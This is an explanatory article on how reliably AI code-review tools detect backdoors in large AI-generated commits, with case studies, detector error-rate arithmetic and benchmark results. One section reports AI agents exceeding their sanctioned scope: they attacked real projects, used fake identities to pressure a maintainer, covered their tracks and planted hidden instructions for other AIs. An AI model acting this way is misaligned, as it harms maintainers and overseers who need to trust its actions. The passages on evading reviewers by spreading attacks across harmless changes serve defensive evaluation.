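# Can AI code-review tools reliably detect backdoors in large AI-generated commits?

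## Backdoors, large commits and how AI reviewers work

In AI code review, a language model reads a proposed change to a program and reports problems before the change becomes part of the program. Depending on the project, the model either advises a human reviewer or can approve changes by itself. Language models also write a growing share of the code under review, often as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a file editor and a command line. An agent can put thousands of lines into a single change. Anyone deciding whether to accept such a change needs to know how far to trust an AI reviewer's approval, especially as evidence that the change contains no backdoor, a hidden way into the program for those who know about it.

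### Commits, diffs and pull requests

Programmers write software as text, called source code, in many separate files. A version control system, usually Git, stores those files and the history of every edit in a repository. A commit is a recorded set of edits to the repository, with a short message from whoever made it. A diff lists the lines that a change adds and removes. If a programmer alters one word in a line, the diff normally shows the old line as removed and the new one as added.

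On platforms such as GitHub, a contributor proposes changes to a project by opening a pull request, which has a title, a description and one or more commits for others to review. Merging the pull request adds those commits to the project's main version, from which developers build the releases that users install.

Many projects also run continuous integration (CI), a set of automatic jobs that compile and test the program after each commit. A failed job typically blocks the change. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) point out in *Not In My Git Yard* that existing CI jobs cannot detect backdoored commits, such as one that adds a hard-coded password. The tests check that the program's existing behavior still works, and a backdoor usually doesn't break it.

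No fixed number of lines makes a commit large. Kokkonis and colleagues describe commit and release diffs of thousands to millions of lines. For an AI reviewer, the practical limit is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, although some products also set their own size limits. Even a diff that fits in the window can leave little room for the surrounding code that explains it.

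The part of a change that matters for security may be tiny. In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) sampled 250 real security fixes from open-source projects. The median file had 707 lines, and the median fix changed five lines. The sample included only fixes that touched a single file, which favours short ones.

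### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden functionality that gives access or privileges to whoever knows its trigger. For example, vsFTPd is a file server that people log in to over a network with a username and password to send or fetch files. In 2011 attackers broke into the site that distributed the program and replaced the official download with an altered version. The altered server looked ordinary to anyone who didn't know the trigger, but entering a username containing ":)" made it open a remote root shell, which is a command line with full control of the machine.

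Help Net Security's *Backdoor in the latest version of vsftpd* reported at the time that vsFTPd's author, Chris Evans, found no obfuscation in the code and expected any major redistributor to notice it. But the diff between the clean and infected releases was 1,407 lines across five files. Kokkonis and colleagues later traced the suspicious behaviour to seven lines in one of those files.

A vulnerability is a flaw an attacker can exploit, whether or not anyone meant to put it there. A typical example is a missing check on the length of an input, which lets an attacker write into memory that the program uses for something else. The program lacks a protection in that case, but it has no secret function. Malicious code that steals credentials, by contrast, looks for passwords or access keys on the machine where it runs and sends them elsewhere. It can do so on every run, without waiting for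 a trigger. The code itself doesn't create a way into the system, though the thief may later use the stolen keys to get in.

These categories overlap because a flaw planted on purpose can look exactly like a mistake. In the "hypocrite commits" affair, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately vulnerable patches to the Linux kernel as if they were honest contributions, and Mitropoulos and colleagues recall that some got past the kernel's review. Tests on known vulnerabilities, such as the one Mitropoulos and colleagues ran, give only indirect evidence of how well AI reviewers detect backdoors, since a reviewer that spots a missing length check may not spot a secret username.

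### The XZ Utils case

XZ Utils is a set of data-compression tools and a library that thousands of other projects include. In 2024 it turned out to contain a backdoor. A trusted maintainer, someone with authority over the project's code, had added it under the pretense of routine maintenance. According to Mitropoulos and colleagues, it escaped detection for months.

The code sat in the project's Git repository and worked in several stages. It became active only when OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely, used the library. It then weakened OpenSSH's check on who may log in. Kokkonis and colleagues class the incident as a supply-chain attack, meaning one that reaches its target through software the target depends on. A reviewer who read only the changes to OpenSSH would not have seen the malicious code, because it was in the library.

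No review stopped the backdoor; performance anomalies revealed it. The attackers had also switched off the project's automatic fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to expose unusual behaviour.

Attackers can also add a backdoor directly through commits, a different method from those used against vsFTPd and XZ Utils. In 2021 intruders breached the Git server of PHP, a programming language widely used on websites, and added commits that would have let outsiders run code on a server by sending it a specially crafted web request. That code never reached an official release. Commit review could in principle have caught the PHP backdoor, but not the one in vsFTPd, which the attackers put into the finished package.

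### How AI-written code can come to contain a backdoor

The simplest route is for a human attacker to direct the agent to write the backdoor, along with as much legitimate code as the change needs. Apart from speed and volume, this differs little from what the PHP intruders did by hand.

An agent can also serve an attacker without its user's knowledge if someone has poisoned its training data or its inputs. Poisoned training data can make a coding assistant write unsafe code in situations the attacker has chosen. Attackers poison inputs through prompt injection, placing instructions in a document, bug report or code comment that the agent reads and follows. Mitropoulos and colleagues cite work by Przymus and colleagues in which crafted bug reports caused automatic repair systems to produce insecure patches. The developer who submits such a patch is honest, so checking the contributor's identity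 gives no protection.

A mistake can have the same effect as a deliberate backdoor. For example, an agent might add an account with a fixed password to make testing easier and leave it in the finished change. Anyone who learns the password can then log in. In the benchmark that Kokkonis and colleagues used, hard-coded credentials in Sudo, a program that grants administrator rights, count as a backdoor. Other mistakes leave ordinary vulnerabilities, which attackers can exploit without a secret trigger.

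The remaining possibility is that an agent acts without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw agents do this on the live internet in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs in which agents using seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond that network and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

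In the most serious incident, a Mythos 5 agent opened a pull request containing malicious code on a public open-source project. It used several fake identities it had created to press the maintainer to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to merge. In another incident, an agent carried out a poisoned-input attack by planting hidden instructions where other AI systems might read them.

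The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the challenge could not be solved within its permitted scope, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed several systems as out of scope but did not specify how the agents could use the open internet. In a follow-up that October, AISI (2026) treated alignment failures, in which a model does not act as intended or respect its limits, as a contributing cause. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not independent events.

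AISI's September figures come from simulations, and no action in them reached a real system. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI used language models to imitate the whole test environment and again disabled the classifiers. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that AISI tested before its public release, completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The GPT-5.5 result comes from a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In the simulations, Astra also posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

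AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of these results, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a simulation. The technical paper, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), adds that the missing safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

Neither set of runs measures how often a coding agent will hide a backdoor in routine work. AISI had given these agents an attack task, and the malicious code went to other people's projects, not into a feature that a developer had requested. The results matter most to maintainers who accept pull requests from strangers. For a company that reviews its own agents' output, they show only that the behaviour is possible.

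### The steps of an AI review

An AI review usually begins when someone opens a pull request. Mitropoulos and colleagues describe one open-source project, xbmc, where the review starts automatically then or when the author marks the request as ready. The system starts a temporary machine, copies the repository onto it and runs the reviewing model with instructions that the project's developers wrote.

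The tool first puts the diff into the model's context window. It normally adds the title, the description and the commit messages, so the model also receives the author's account of the change.

The system then gathers context from the repository, because a diff shows only the altered lines and perhaps a few around them. If a new line calls a function defined in another file, its safety may depend on what that function does, which the diff does not show. The form of GitHub Copilot that Mitropoulos and colleagues studied works mainly from the diff and the accompanying text. Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic, can search the project's files, read its Git history and search the web.

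Next the model reads, and it may call tools as it goes. It might open one file, find a reference to another and open that too. Each result takes up more of the context window. Because the model chooses what to open, it can finish a review without reading all the relevant files. The instructions also shape the search. For example, xbmc's instructions require an extremely concise review and list security vulnerabilities alongside crashes, performance problems, logic errors and style guide violations.

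Finally, the tool comments on the pull request, approves it or rejects it. Under the xbmc instructions, the model should comment if it has found issues and approve if everything looks good.

A commenting assistant and an agent that can approve changes may run on the same model, but an error by the agent is more serious. With a commenting assistant, a person reads the change and decides whether to merge it. That person may catch a backdoor the assistant missed, although a clean report may make them read less closely. An agent that can approve changes can supply an approval required by the project's rules. If the rules require only one approval, the agent's review may be the last check before the merge.

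### Four outcomes and five measures

A reviewer's verdict on a change can turn out in four ways.

| | Reviewer flags the change | Reviewer passes the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad change** | True positive (TP): a catch | False negative (FN): a miss |
| **Harmless change** | False positive (FP): a false alarm | True negative (TN): a correct pass |

The detection rate is the share of bad changes that the reviewer flags, TP / (TP + FN). The miss rate is the share of bad changes that it passes, FN / (TP + FN), which equals one minus the detection rate. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless changes that it flags, FP / (FP + TN). Precision is the share of flagged changes that are bad, TP / (TP + FP). The base rate is the share of all reviewed changes that are bad, (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN).

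Counting flags alone can overstate how well a reviewer handles a large change. Thousands of lines nearly always contain something to criticise, so a reviewer can flag a change that contains a backdoor because of an unrelated function. To avoid this problem, Mitropoulos and colleagues read every alarm on vulnerable code and compared it with the actual fix. They marked an alarm correct only if the model had identified the real vulnerability, and kept separate counts of alarms about a different issue and vague warnings that named nothing specific.

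## Which error rates would count as reliable

Judging whether a reviewer is reliable requires both its detection rate and its false alarm rate, measured at the same setting, because a reviewer can detect 100% of backdoors by flagging every change or raise no false alarms by passing every change. Even with both rates, the number of real alarms and missed attacks depends on the base rate, the share of changes that contain a backdoor, which varies from one stream of changes to another.

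Datadog, a company that sells monitoring and security software, has published enough figures to work through a real case. Its internal and public repositories receive nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, and a system called BewAIre checks them for malicious code. According to Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, a language model receives the diff with details such as the author and the type of repository, classifies the change as benign or malicious, and writes a reason. Security engineers investigate the changes classified as malicious.

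### How Datadog built and tuned its reviewer

The team found no existing set of malicious pull requests, so it spent several months labelling its own. It gathered real attacks on open-source projects and added simulated ones, written by hand and with language models. The simulated attacks included credential theft, altered CI jobs and small increases in permissions. The benign controls came from Datadog's repositories and ranged from simple bug fixes to large reorganisations of code. They included safe changes that look risky.

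Early prototypes had a false alarm rate of over 10%, and six months of tuning brought it below 0.03%. The team wrote recurring mistakes into the model's instructions, excluded patterns it considered safe, such as demo environments, and added hundreds of labelled pull requests. It also tried newer models, but most of the improvement came from better instructions and data. Large diffs made the verdicts worse, so the team had the system split them into pieces.

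The system then ran in shadow mode for several months, reviewing real changes while security staff judged each alert true or false. Datadog's attack-simulation teams also tried to evade detection.

This kind of tuning can make the results look better than they are. A malicious change that resembles an excluded pattern might pass, and the false alarm rate would not reflect the miss. If the examples used for tuning stay in the test set, the score rises partly because the instructions already cover them. Lamb and colleagues do not describe a separate set for the final test.

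### The tj-actions attack as a test

Datadog also ran the system on commits from known attacks. One of those attacks hit tj-actions/changed-files, a ready-made CI step that lists the files a pull request or commit has changed. Over 23,000 repositories used it, according to a copy of the security advisory at Ecosyste.ms. In March 2025 an attacker used a stolen access token to add a commit that collected secrets from the CI machine's memory and printed them in the build logs. The attacker then moved the project's version tags, which other projects use to request a particular release, to point to the malicious commit. Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066* lists the tags from v1 to v45.0.7 as affected, so even projects that requested an old release ran the malicious code.

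*Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists access keys, GitHub tokens and private encryption keys among the exposed secrets. The security company StepSecurity discovered the attack after noticing an unexpected network connection, according to Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack*. As in the XZ Utils case, the malicious code was in another project's repository, so the affected projects had no new diff to review.

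Datadog's system classified a commit from the attack as malicious. The stated reasons included an encoded script, a misleading commit message and a missing signature. (Lamb and colleagues give a commit identifier beginning f0d342d, while Tenable's record has 0e58ed8, and they do not explain the difference.) The system also flagged a commit from an attack on Nx, a build tool. It detected every malicious commit tied to the known compromises of npm packages in Datadog's collection (npm is the main registry for JavaScript code).

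All of these attacks were already public, so a model may have read about them in training. *MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in a detector of malicious code that can run on different language models. With GPT-4o, the detector found 97.0% of malicious Python packages released before the model's training ended and 91.0% of those released afterwards. Across two models and two programming languages, the detection rate was lower for the newer packages in three of the four comparisons and higher in the fourth. The older and newer packages came from different collections, so training may not explain the whole difference.

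### What Datadog's figures imply

On a test set of "hundreds" of pull requests, Lamb and colleagues report accuracy above 99.3% and balanced accuracy above 93.5%. They also report the 0.03% false alarm rate. These are the company's own figures for a tool it offers to customers. They leave out the detection rate on the full test set, but balanced accuracy gives a lower bound for it:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + share of harmless changes passed) / 2

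A balanced accuracy of 93.5% means that the detection rate and the share of harmless changes passed add up to 187%. The share of harmless changes passed cannot exceed 100%, so the detection rate must be at least 87%, and the system could have missed up to 13% of the malicious changes in the test. The miss rate may be lower, because 93.5% is a minimum and any false alarms would imply a higher detection rate for the same balanced accuracy.

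The 0.03% false alarm rate cannot come from the same test set, because a single false alarm among 999 harmless changes is already a rate of 0.1%. A rate of 0.03% means one false alarm in about 3,300 harmless changes. The months in shadow mode would have supplied enough changes, but Datadog does not report how many it used to calculate the rate. The detection and false alarm rates therefore probably describe different sets of changes, perhaps at different stages of tuning.

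*From single pull requests to full software packages* (Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues) gives clearer counts for a later version. A cheap model screens every change, and a stronger model with access to tools investigates whatever the first one flags. On 690 test diffs, the second stage raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false alarms from 17 to zero. Those accuracies correspond to 18 errors before and one after, so subtracting the false alarms leaves one missed malicious change in each case. The miss rate remains unknown without the number of malicious diffs among the 690, because one miss would be 1% of 100 malicious diffs but 10% of ten.

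Seventeen false alarms in at most 690 harmless changes is a rate of at least 2.4%, about 80 times the earlier rate of 0.03%. The team had set the first stage to flag changes more readily, and the test set may contain more difficult cases than ordinary work does.

The second stage can remove false alarms, but it cannot catch what the first stage missed, because it reviews only what the first stage flags. For example, the first stage used to accept web domains that imitated Datadog's own, until the team added an automatic check against a list of lookalikes. The newer system detected 95.5% of a separate set of confirmed malicious packages.

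### How the base rate changes the result

Datadog has not published the share of its pull requests that are malicious. If, for illustration, it were one in 100,000, then 10,000 pull requests a week would contain 0.1 malicious ones on average, or one every ten weeks. A detection rate of 87% would produce about 0.09 true alarms a week, and a false alarm rate of 0.03% would produce about three false ones, so roughly one alarm in 35 would be real. The prototype's false alarm rate of 10% would produce about 1,000 false alarms a week.

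The share of real alarms changes sharply with the assumed base rate. The figures below keep the detection rate at 87%.

| Assumed base rate | Malicious changes a week | Real alarms at a 0.03% false alarm rate | Real alarms at a 10% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 11,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | about 1 in 4 | 1 in 1,150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | about 3 in 4 | 1 in 116 |

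The highest of these base rates is realistic for PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, where strangers can publish code. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2022) cites about 20,000 new releases a week, while PyPI's administrators reported removing about 20 malicious packages a week.

The base rate can also differ within one company. On 27 February 2026, an account that claimed to be an AI agent opened two malicious pull requests in a public Datadog repository, 18 minutes apart. *When an AI agent came knocking* reports that BewAIre flagged both. Datadog receives dozens of pull requests from outsiders each week, so the malicious share of outside requests that week was probably a few per cent. An average over all 10,000 requests would not show this difference.

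The alerts did not stop the attack. The first alert arrived about half a minute after the pull request opened, and by then the CI system had already tried to run the attacker's command. The attacker's second attempt did run code, but limits on what CI jobs may change protected the main version of the project.

### Why accuracy misleads when attacks are rare

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. When nearly every change is harmless, a reviewer can score close to 100% by passing everything. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, give an example with about 91,800 PyPI packages, 216 of them malicious. Their detector is a conventional machine-learning classifier, not a language model, but the same arithmetic applies. They set different limits on its false alarm rate.

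| False alarm limit | Detection rate | False alarms in 37 days | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.7% | 9,152 | 2.1% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 83.3% | 781 | 18.7% | 99.1% |
| 0.1% | 42.6% | 81 | 53.2% | 99.78% |

The setting with the highest accuracy in the table missed more than half of the malicious packages. A detector that labeled every package safe would have had 99.76% accuracy.

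### Why misses stay out of sight

Reviewers can identify false alarms by checking the alerts, but a missed backdoor looks like a correct pass until it causes harm or someone finds it by other means, as happened with XZ Utils. Datadog's shadow mode had the same limitation because staff judged the alerts, so their count would have left out any malicious change that didn't raise one.

Other large deployments show the same gap. Zhao and colleagues scanned 120,000 GitHub repositories and flagged 1,553. Manual review confirmed 564 as malicious and 502 as false alarms. The remaining 487 were openly labelled as tools for security testing, research or malware collection. Precision is 36% if these 487 count as false alarms and 53% if they are left out. The reviewers did not check the other 118,000 or so repositories, so nobody can calculate the detection rate. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a detector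 that flagged 144 of 64,348 PyPI packages, of which 113 were malicious, a precision of 78%. Its detection rate in that trial is also unknown.

The figures that AI companies publish for their own reviewers mostly concern ordinary bugs and vulnerabilities, and they too provide little information about misses. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports 792 critical findings in more than 1.2 million commits and a fall of more than 50% in false positive rates, but gives neither the starting level nor a miss rate. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. The same tool reported findings in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, so a finding on a large change is not by itself a sign of a backdoor.

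*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) measured detection for OpenAI's Codex reviewer, but only on issues that people had already identified, so bugs that both the reviewer and the people missed could not count against it. In daily use, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That figure shows how useful the comments are, but not how many bugs the reviewer missed.

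### When low precision is acceptable

Whether one real alarm in 35 is good enough depends on the cost of checking the other 34. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of showing a finding to a developer as:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

P(correct) is the chance that the finding is real, and P(incorrect) is the chance that it is not. C(saved) is the harm avoided, C(human verification) is the cost of checking, and C(false alarm) is any further damage from a wrong finding, such as lost trust.

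Suppose, for illustration, that a check costs $50, a caught backdoor saves $100,000 and a false alarm does no further damage. Alarms are then worth checking if more than one in 2,000 is real. If one in 35 is real, the team spends about $1,750 on checks for each backdoor it catches. If one in 11,500 is real, it spends $575,000 and would do better to switch the AI reviewer off.

Frequent false alarms do further damage because people stop taking alarms seriously. PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and abandoned its checks two years later. The administrators had about 20 minutes a week for reports, at roughly a minute each, and reviewing the truly malicious packages already took all of that time. Vu and colleagues found that the administrators considered even a 0.01% false alarm rate too high. They were willing to miss some malicious packages because they mainly wanted to clear out frequent,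 low-effort attacks.

A company that watches fewer packages can use a more sensitive setting. Montaruli and colleagues ran their detector, at the 10% limit, on 1,596 package releases that a multinational software company depended on. It raised 46 false alarms in 37 days, or 1.24 a day, which a security engineer could check in minutes. The false alarm rate was 2.9%, well below the 10% limit set on general PyPI traffic. A rate measured on one stream of code may therefore not hold for another. No attack hit those packages during the trial, so it provided no detection rate.

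### What an approval is worth

Someone about to merge a change needs to know the chance that it is malicious even though the reviewer passed it. With a detection rate of 87% and a base rate of one in 100,000, that chance is about one in 770,000. It is this low largely because malicious changes are rare to begin with; the approval cuts the risk by a factor of nearly eight. If a change already has a one-in-100 chance of being malicious, the same approval leaves a risk of about one in 760.

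This calculation assumes that an attacker tries once. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of passing, five attempts would give roughly even odds of getting at least one through. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately set their reviewer to a somewhat lower detection rate to reduce false alarms, so a clean review from it is weaker evidence of safety than one from a more sensitive version. They warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

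A team can set its own standard from how many alarms it can check and how many misses it can accept. At 10,000 changes a week, and assuming one in 100,000 is malicious, about five malicious changes arrive each year. A 13% miss rate would let through about two every three years. To let through only one in ten years, the reviewer would need a detection rate of about 98%. If the team can check five alarms a week, the false alarm rate must also stay below about 0.05%.

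Datadog's published false alarm rate would meet that limit, but its balanced accuracy does not establish a 98% detection rate. Neither Lamb and colleagues nor Doutre and colleagues report a separate detection rate for large pull requests, on which the early system performed worse.

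## How often AI reviewers catch planted malicious code

Datadog's figures don't measure how often an AI reviewer catches an attack inside a large change. Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) tested this more directly in *PRWeaver*. They planted 208 attacks in copies of ten real open-source projects and counted how many each of six AI reviewing systems found. When an attack arrived alone in a pull request, the detection rate ranged from 42% to 79%, depending on the system. When the reviewer had to read the attack together with 24 harmless pull requests, it fell to between 16% and 22%.

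### How the attacks were made

Wang and colleagues used an AI coding tool, Claude Code, to write the attacks. One session studied a project and proposed ways to harm it, a second wrote a complete attack, and a third divided the attack into parts for later tests. Each later session started fresh, with only the finished output of the one before.

Every attack needed a proof of concept, a program that carries out the attack and checks for a specific forbidden result. It had to fail on the original project and succeed on the altered one, and the project's own relevant tests had to keep passing. A model's claim that the code was exploitable did not count. Two people then independently checked each case, including whether the proof of concept matched the claimed harm. They agreed on 94.1% of their judgments before discussing the rest.

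The attacks affect logins, permissions, payments, private data, the handling of untrusted input and service availability. The paper describes two in detail, one involving gift cards in Pretix, a program for selling tickets, and the other a login feature. In both, the malicious code loosens existing checks. They are closer to the "hypocrite commits" sent to the Linux kernel than to the secret username in vsFTPd.

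### What counted as a detection

An attack counted as detected only if the AI reviewer reported a finding that identified the harmful capability and connected it to a pull request containing part of the attack. When an attack was spread over several pull requests, one such finding anywhere in the series was enough.

An AI reviewer can block a malicious change without identifying the vulnerability in it, so the share of changes blocked can be much higher than the share correctly diagnosed. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 31 malicious pull requests to CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer. It blocked 24 (77%) but named the real vulnerability in only 16 (52%). In one case from the paper, a reviewer blocked a change because of the way it displayed secrets. Fixing only that problem would have left the real flaw in place, which was a missing ownership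 check that let one project reach another's data.

The gap was widest when the flaw was an omission, such as a missing permission check. CodeRabbit blocked nine of 14 such changes and named the flaw in three. In these cases there is no suspicious line, so a reviewer must work out from other code that a check is needed.

PRWeaver used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to judge whether each review met the standard. The model received the review and a description of the planted harm, but not the name of the system that wrote the review. Wang and colleagues also labelled a sample by hand, but they do not report how often the model's judgments matched their labels.

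Other tests give mixed evidence on how much the choice of judge matters. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three judge models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored the same reviews of 174 pull requests with known defects. They agreed on which systems scored higher but not on the scores themselves. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), three judges agreed almost perfectly with one another and closely matched human labels on a sample of 40. The comparisons between systems in PRWeaver are therefore probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

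### Detection when the attack arrives alone

In the simplest test, a single pull request contained the complete attack and no other changes. Wang and colleagues ran Claude Code, GitHub Copilot's code review, and Alibaba's open-source tool OpenCodeReview, each with two models.

| Review tool | Model | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42% |
| OpenCodeReview | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% |
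| Copilot | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61% |
| Copilot | GPT-5.4 mini | 64% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% |

The best system missed about 44 of the 208 attacks and the weakest about 121.

Changing the model changed the detection rate by 14 percentage points in OpenCodeReview, 12 in Claude Code and three in Copilot. The choice of tool mattered about as much. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in all three, detection ranged from 56% to 67%, because each tool has its own instructions and way of searching the project. Buyers therefore can't infer a product's detection rate from its model alone.

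The small differences mean little because a rate measured on 208 attacks has a margin of error of about six points either way. Each system also reviewed each attack only once, and a language model can give different answers to the same request, so a second run might have caught more or fewer attacks.

The ranking of the models also varies between tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller and cheaper Haiku 4.5 in PRWeaver, but Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, found Haiku slightly ahead on 150 reviews of ordinary bugs. Haiku reported more findings and caught more of the bugs, but a higher share of Sonnet's findings were correct.

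Suppose a change has a one-in-100 chance of being malicious before review, and the reviewer passes every harmless change. A clean review from a system with a 79% detection rate leaves a risk of about one in 470. With a 42% detection rate, the risk is about one in 170. The same calculation in the previous section gave one in 760 for Datadog's system, using the inferred lower bound of 87% for its detection rate.

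The test was also easier than reviewing a large commit, because the pull request contained only the attack. Wang and colleagues do not report the attacks' length in lines, but about 95% of the attacks were divided into only two or three parts.

When the same attacks were spread over several pull requests, detection stayed the same or rose by up to 5 points, perhaps because the reviewer had several chances to catch them. Placing harmless work between or alongside the parts of an attack lowered detection by 5 to 18 points compared with spreading alone. With this harmless work added, the strongest system, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, missed about a third of the attacks.

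### Detection when many changes share one context

The test most relevant to commit size varied how much the model read at once. Wang and colleagues surrounded each attack with up to 24 real, harmless pull requests from the same project. The tools reviewed each pull request separately, as they normally would, or received the whole series in a single context. All three tools used Claude Haiku 4.5 for this test.

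| Review tool | Attack alone in one pull request | With 24 harmless pull requests, reviewed separately | With 24 harmless pull requests, read together |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | 56% | 50% | 16% |
| Claude Code | 67% | 60% | 22% |
| Copilot | 61% | 54% | 22% |

Claude Code found about 125 attacks when it reviewed the pull requests separately and 46 when it read them together. The tools' detection rate fell steadily as the number of harmless pull requests in a joint review rose, but adding all 24 lowered it by only 8 to 11 points when the tools reviewed each one separately.

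At these detection rates, a clean review of the combined material provides almost no evidence that it is safe. If the chance of an attack was one in 100 before the review, a clean result from a reviewer that catches 22% of attacks lowers it only to about one in 130.

When the tools reviewed each pull request separately, they detected more of the malicious code if they could look up earlier changes in the Git history. With 16 harmless pull requests in the series, hiding the history lowered detection from 55% to 44% for OpenCodeReview, from 65% to 61% for Claude Code and from 56% to 52% for Copilot. Reading all the changes together lowered detection by much more than these 4 to 11 points, so the problem was having to read all that code at once, rather than having access to it.

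Wang and colleagues do not claim to know what happens inside the model. One possible explanation is that AI reviewers keep their reports short. Nine of the ten models that Yang and colleagues tested averaged two to four findings per review. If a model reports a similar number when it reads more than 20 pull requests, it may list other faults and leave out the attack.

Extra text in the prompt may also make models miss more problems. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested eight models on real pull requests and compared their findings with the issues that human reviewers had raised. Given the diff and a short summary, the models found 15% to 31% of those issues. All eight did worse when the prompt also contained surrounding code and information about the program's behaviour, and worse again when it included details of the program's tests. The prompts grew only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens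 (word fragments), so the models had not reached their input limits. Kumar attributes the decline to the added material spreading the models' attention more thinly. None of the pull requests added more than 797 lines, so the experiment provides little evidence about very large ones.

### How far the result applies to one large commit

A series of pull requests read together only approximates a large commit. Wang and colleagues do not give the series' length in lines. If the harmless pull requests were about as long as the median change in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, 189 lines, then 24 of them would total roughly 4,500 lines, an amount a coding agent can produce in one change.

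But a large commit usually serves one purpose, and its parts depend on one another. The harmless pull requests in PRWeaver were unrelated to the attack and did not touch the same files. Their variety may have distracted the reviewer more than a single feature would have, or it may have made the attack stand out. PRWeaver also required the reviewer to link its finding to the right pull request, which isn't necessary when reviewing a single commit.

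Another difference is that an AI wrote only the attacks in PRWeaver, while the harmless changes came from the projects' own histories. In a large AI-generated commit, a model would have written both, and PRWeaver provides no evidence on whether that makes the malicious part easier to find.

Finally, the result comes from one fairly weak model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest detection rate of the ten models that Yang and colleagues tested on ordinary bugs. A stronger model's detection rate might fall less when it reads many changes together, but Wang and colleagues did not repeat the test with Sonnet 4.6.

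### Dangerous edits that the reviewer described but did not report

The reviewer missed some attacks even though it had found the relevant lines. One PRWeaver attack changed a "trust this browser" feature, which lets a site remember a browser that its user has approved. The malicious version no longer tied that approval to the user's password and made the site accept the approval for longer. A thief who stole the cookie that identifies the browser could therefore keep using it after the owner had reset the password and after the cookie should have expired.

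The reviewer described both edits correctly but treated them as deliberate compromises between security and convenience. It raised no security finding and never stated what the two edits together allowed an attacker to do.

PRWeaver counts this as a miss, which is right if software acts only on the reviewer's findings or verdict. If the reviewer were instead an assistant that writes comments for a person to read, someone who read its full text might have noticed that a password reset no longer ended the approval.

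Chen and colleagues found a related gap between identifying a flaw and blocking the change. They built a reviewer, PRGuard, that first proposes possible vulnerabilities and then looks for evidence that each one is real. It blocks a change only when the second stage confirms the complete chain of evidence. That rule should reduce false alarms, but it also lets some identified flaws through. On 37 pull requests that visibly removed a protection, PRGuard identified every flaw with both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4-pro, but blocked only 26 of the changes with GPT-5.5 and 33 with DeepSeek v4-pro.

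### The missing false alarm rate

Every PRWeaver test case includes an attack, so the study provides a detection rate but no false alarm rate. A reviewer must name the planted capability to score, which rules out vague warnings, but it could still score by listing many specific suspicions, one of which happens to be right. The study does not count how many wrong findings accompanied each correct one.

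Chen and colleagues did include controls. Their malicious pull requests came partly from real security fixes that they had altered so that a flaw remained or returned, and the complete fixes served as the harmless versions. (Reversing real fixes is also the method that Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026), in *Sevra-Bench*, used to make malicious pull requests.)

| PRGuard's model | Malicious changes blocked | Harmless changes wrongly blocked |
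|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43 of 63 (68%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| DeepSeek v4-pro | 49 of 63 (78%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |

Five false alarms in fifty controls are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%. All the controls changed security-related code, which probably triggers more alarms than ordinary changes do. If the 8% rate applied to all pull requests, a company with 10,000 a week would get about 800 false alarms, compared with three at the rate Datadog reports.

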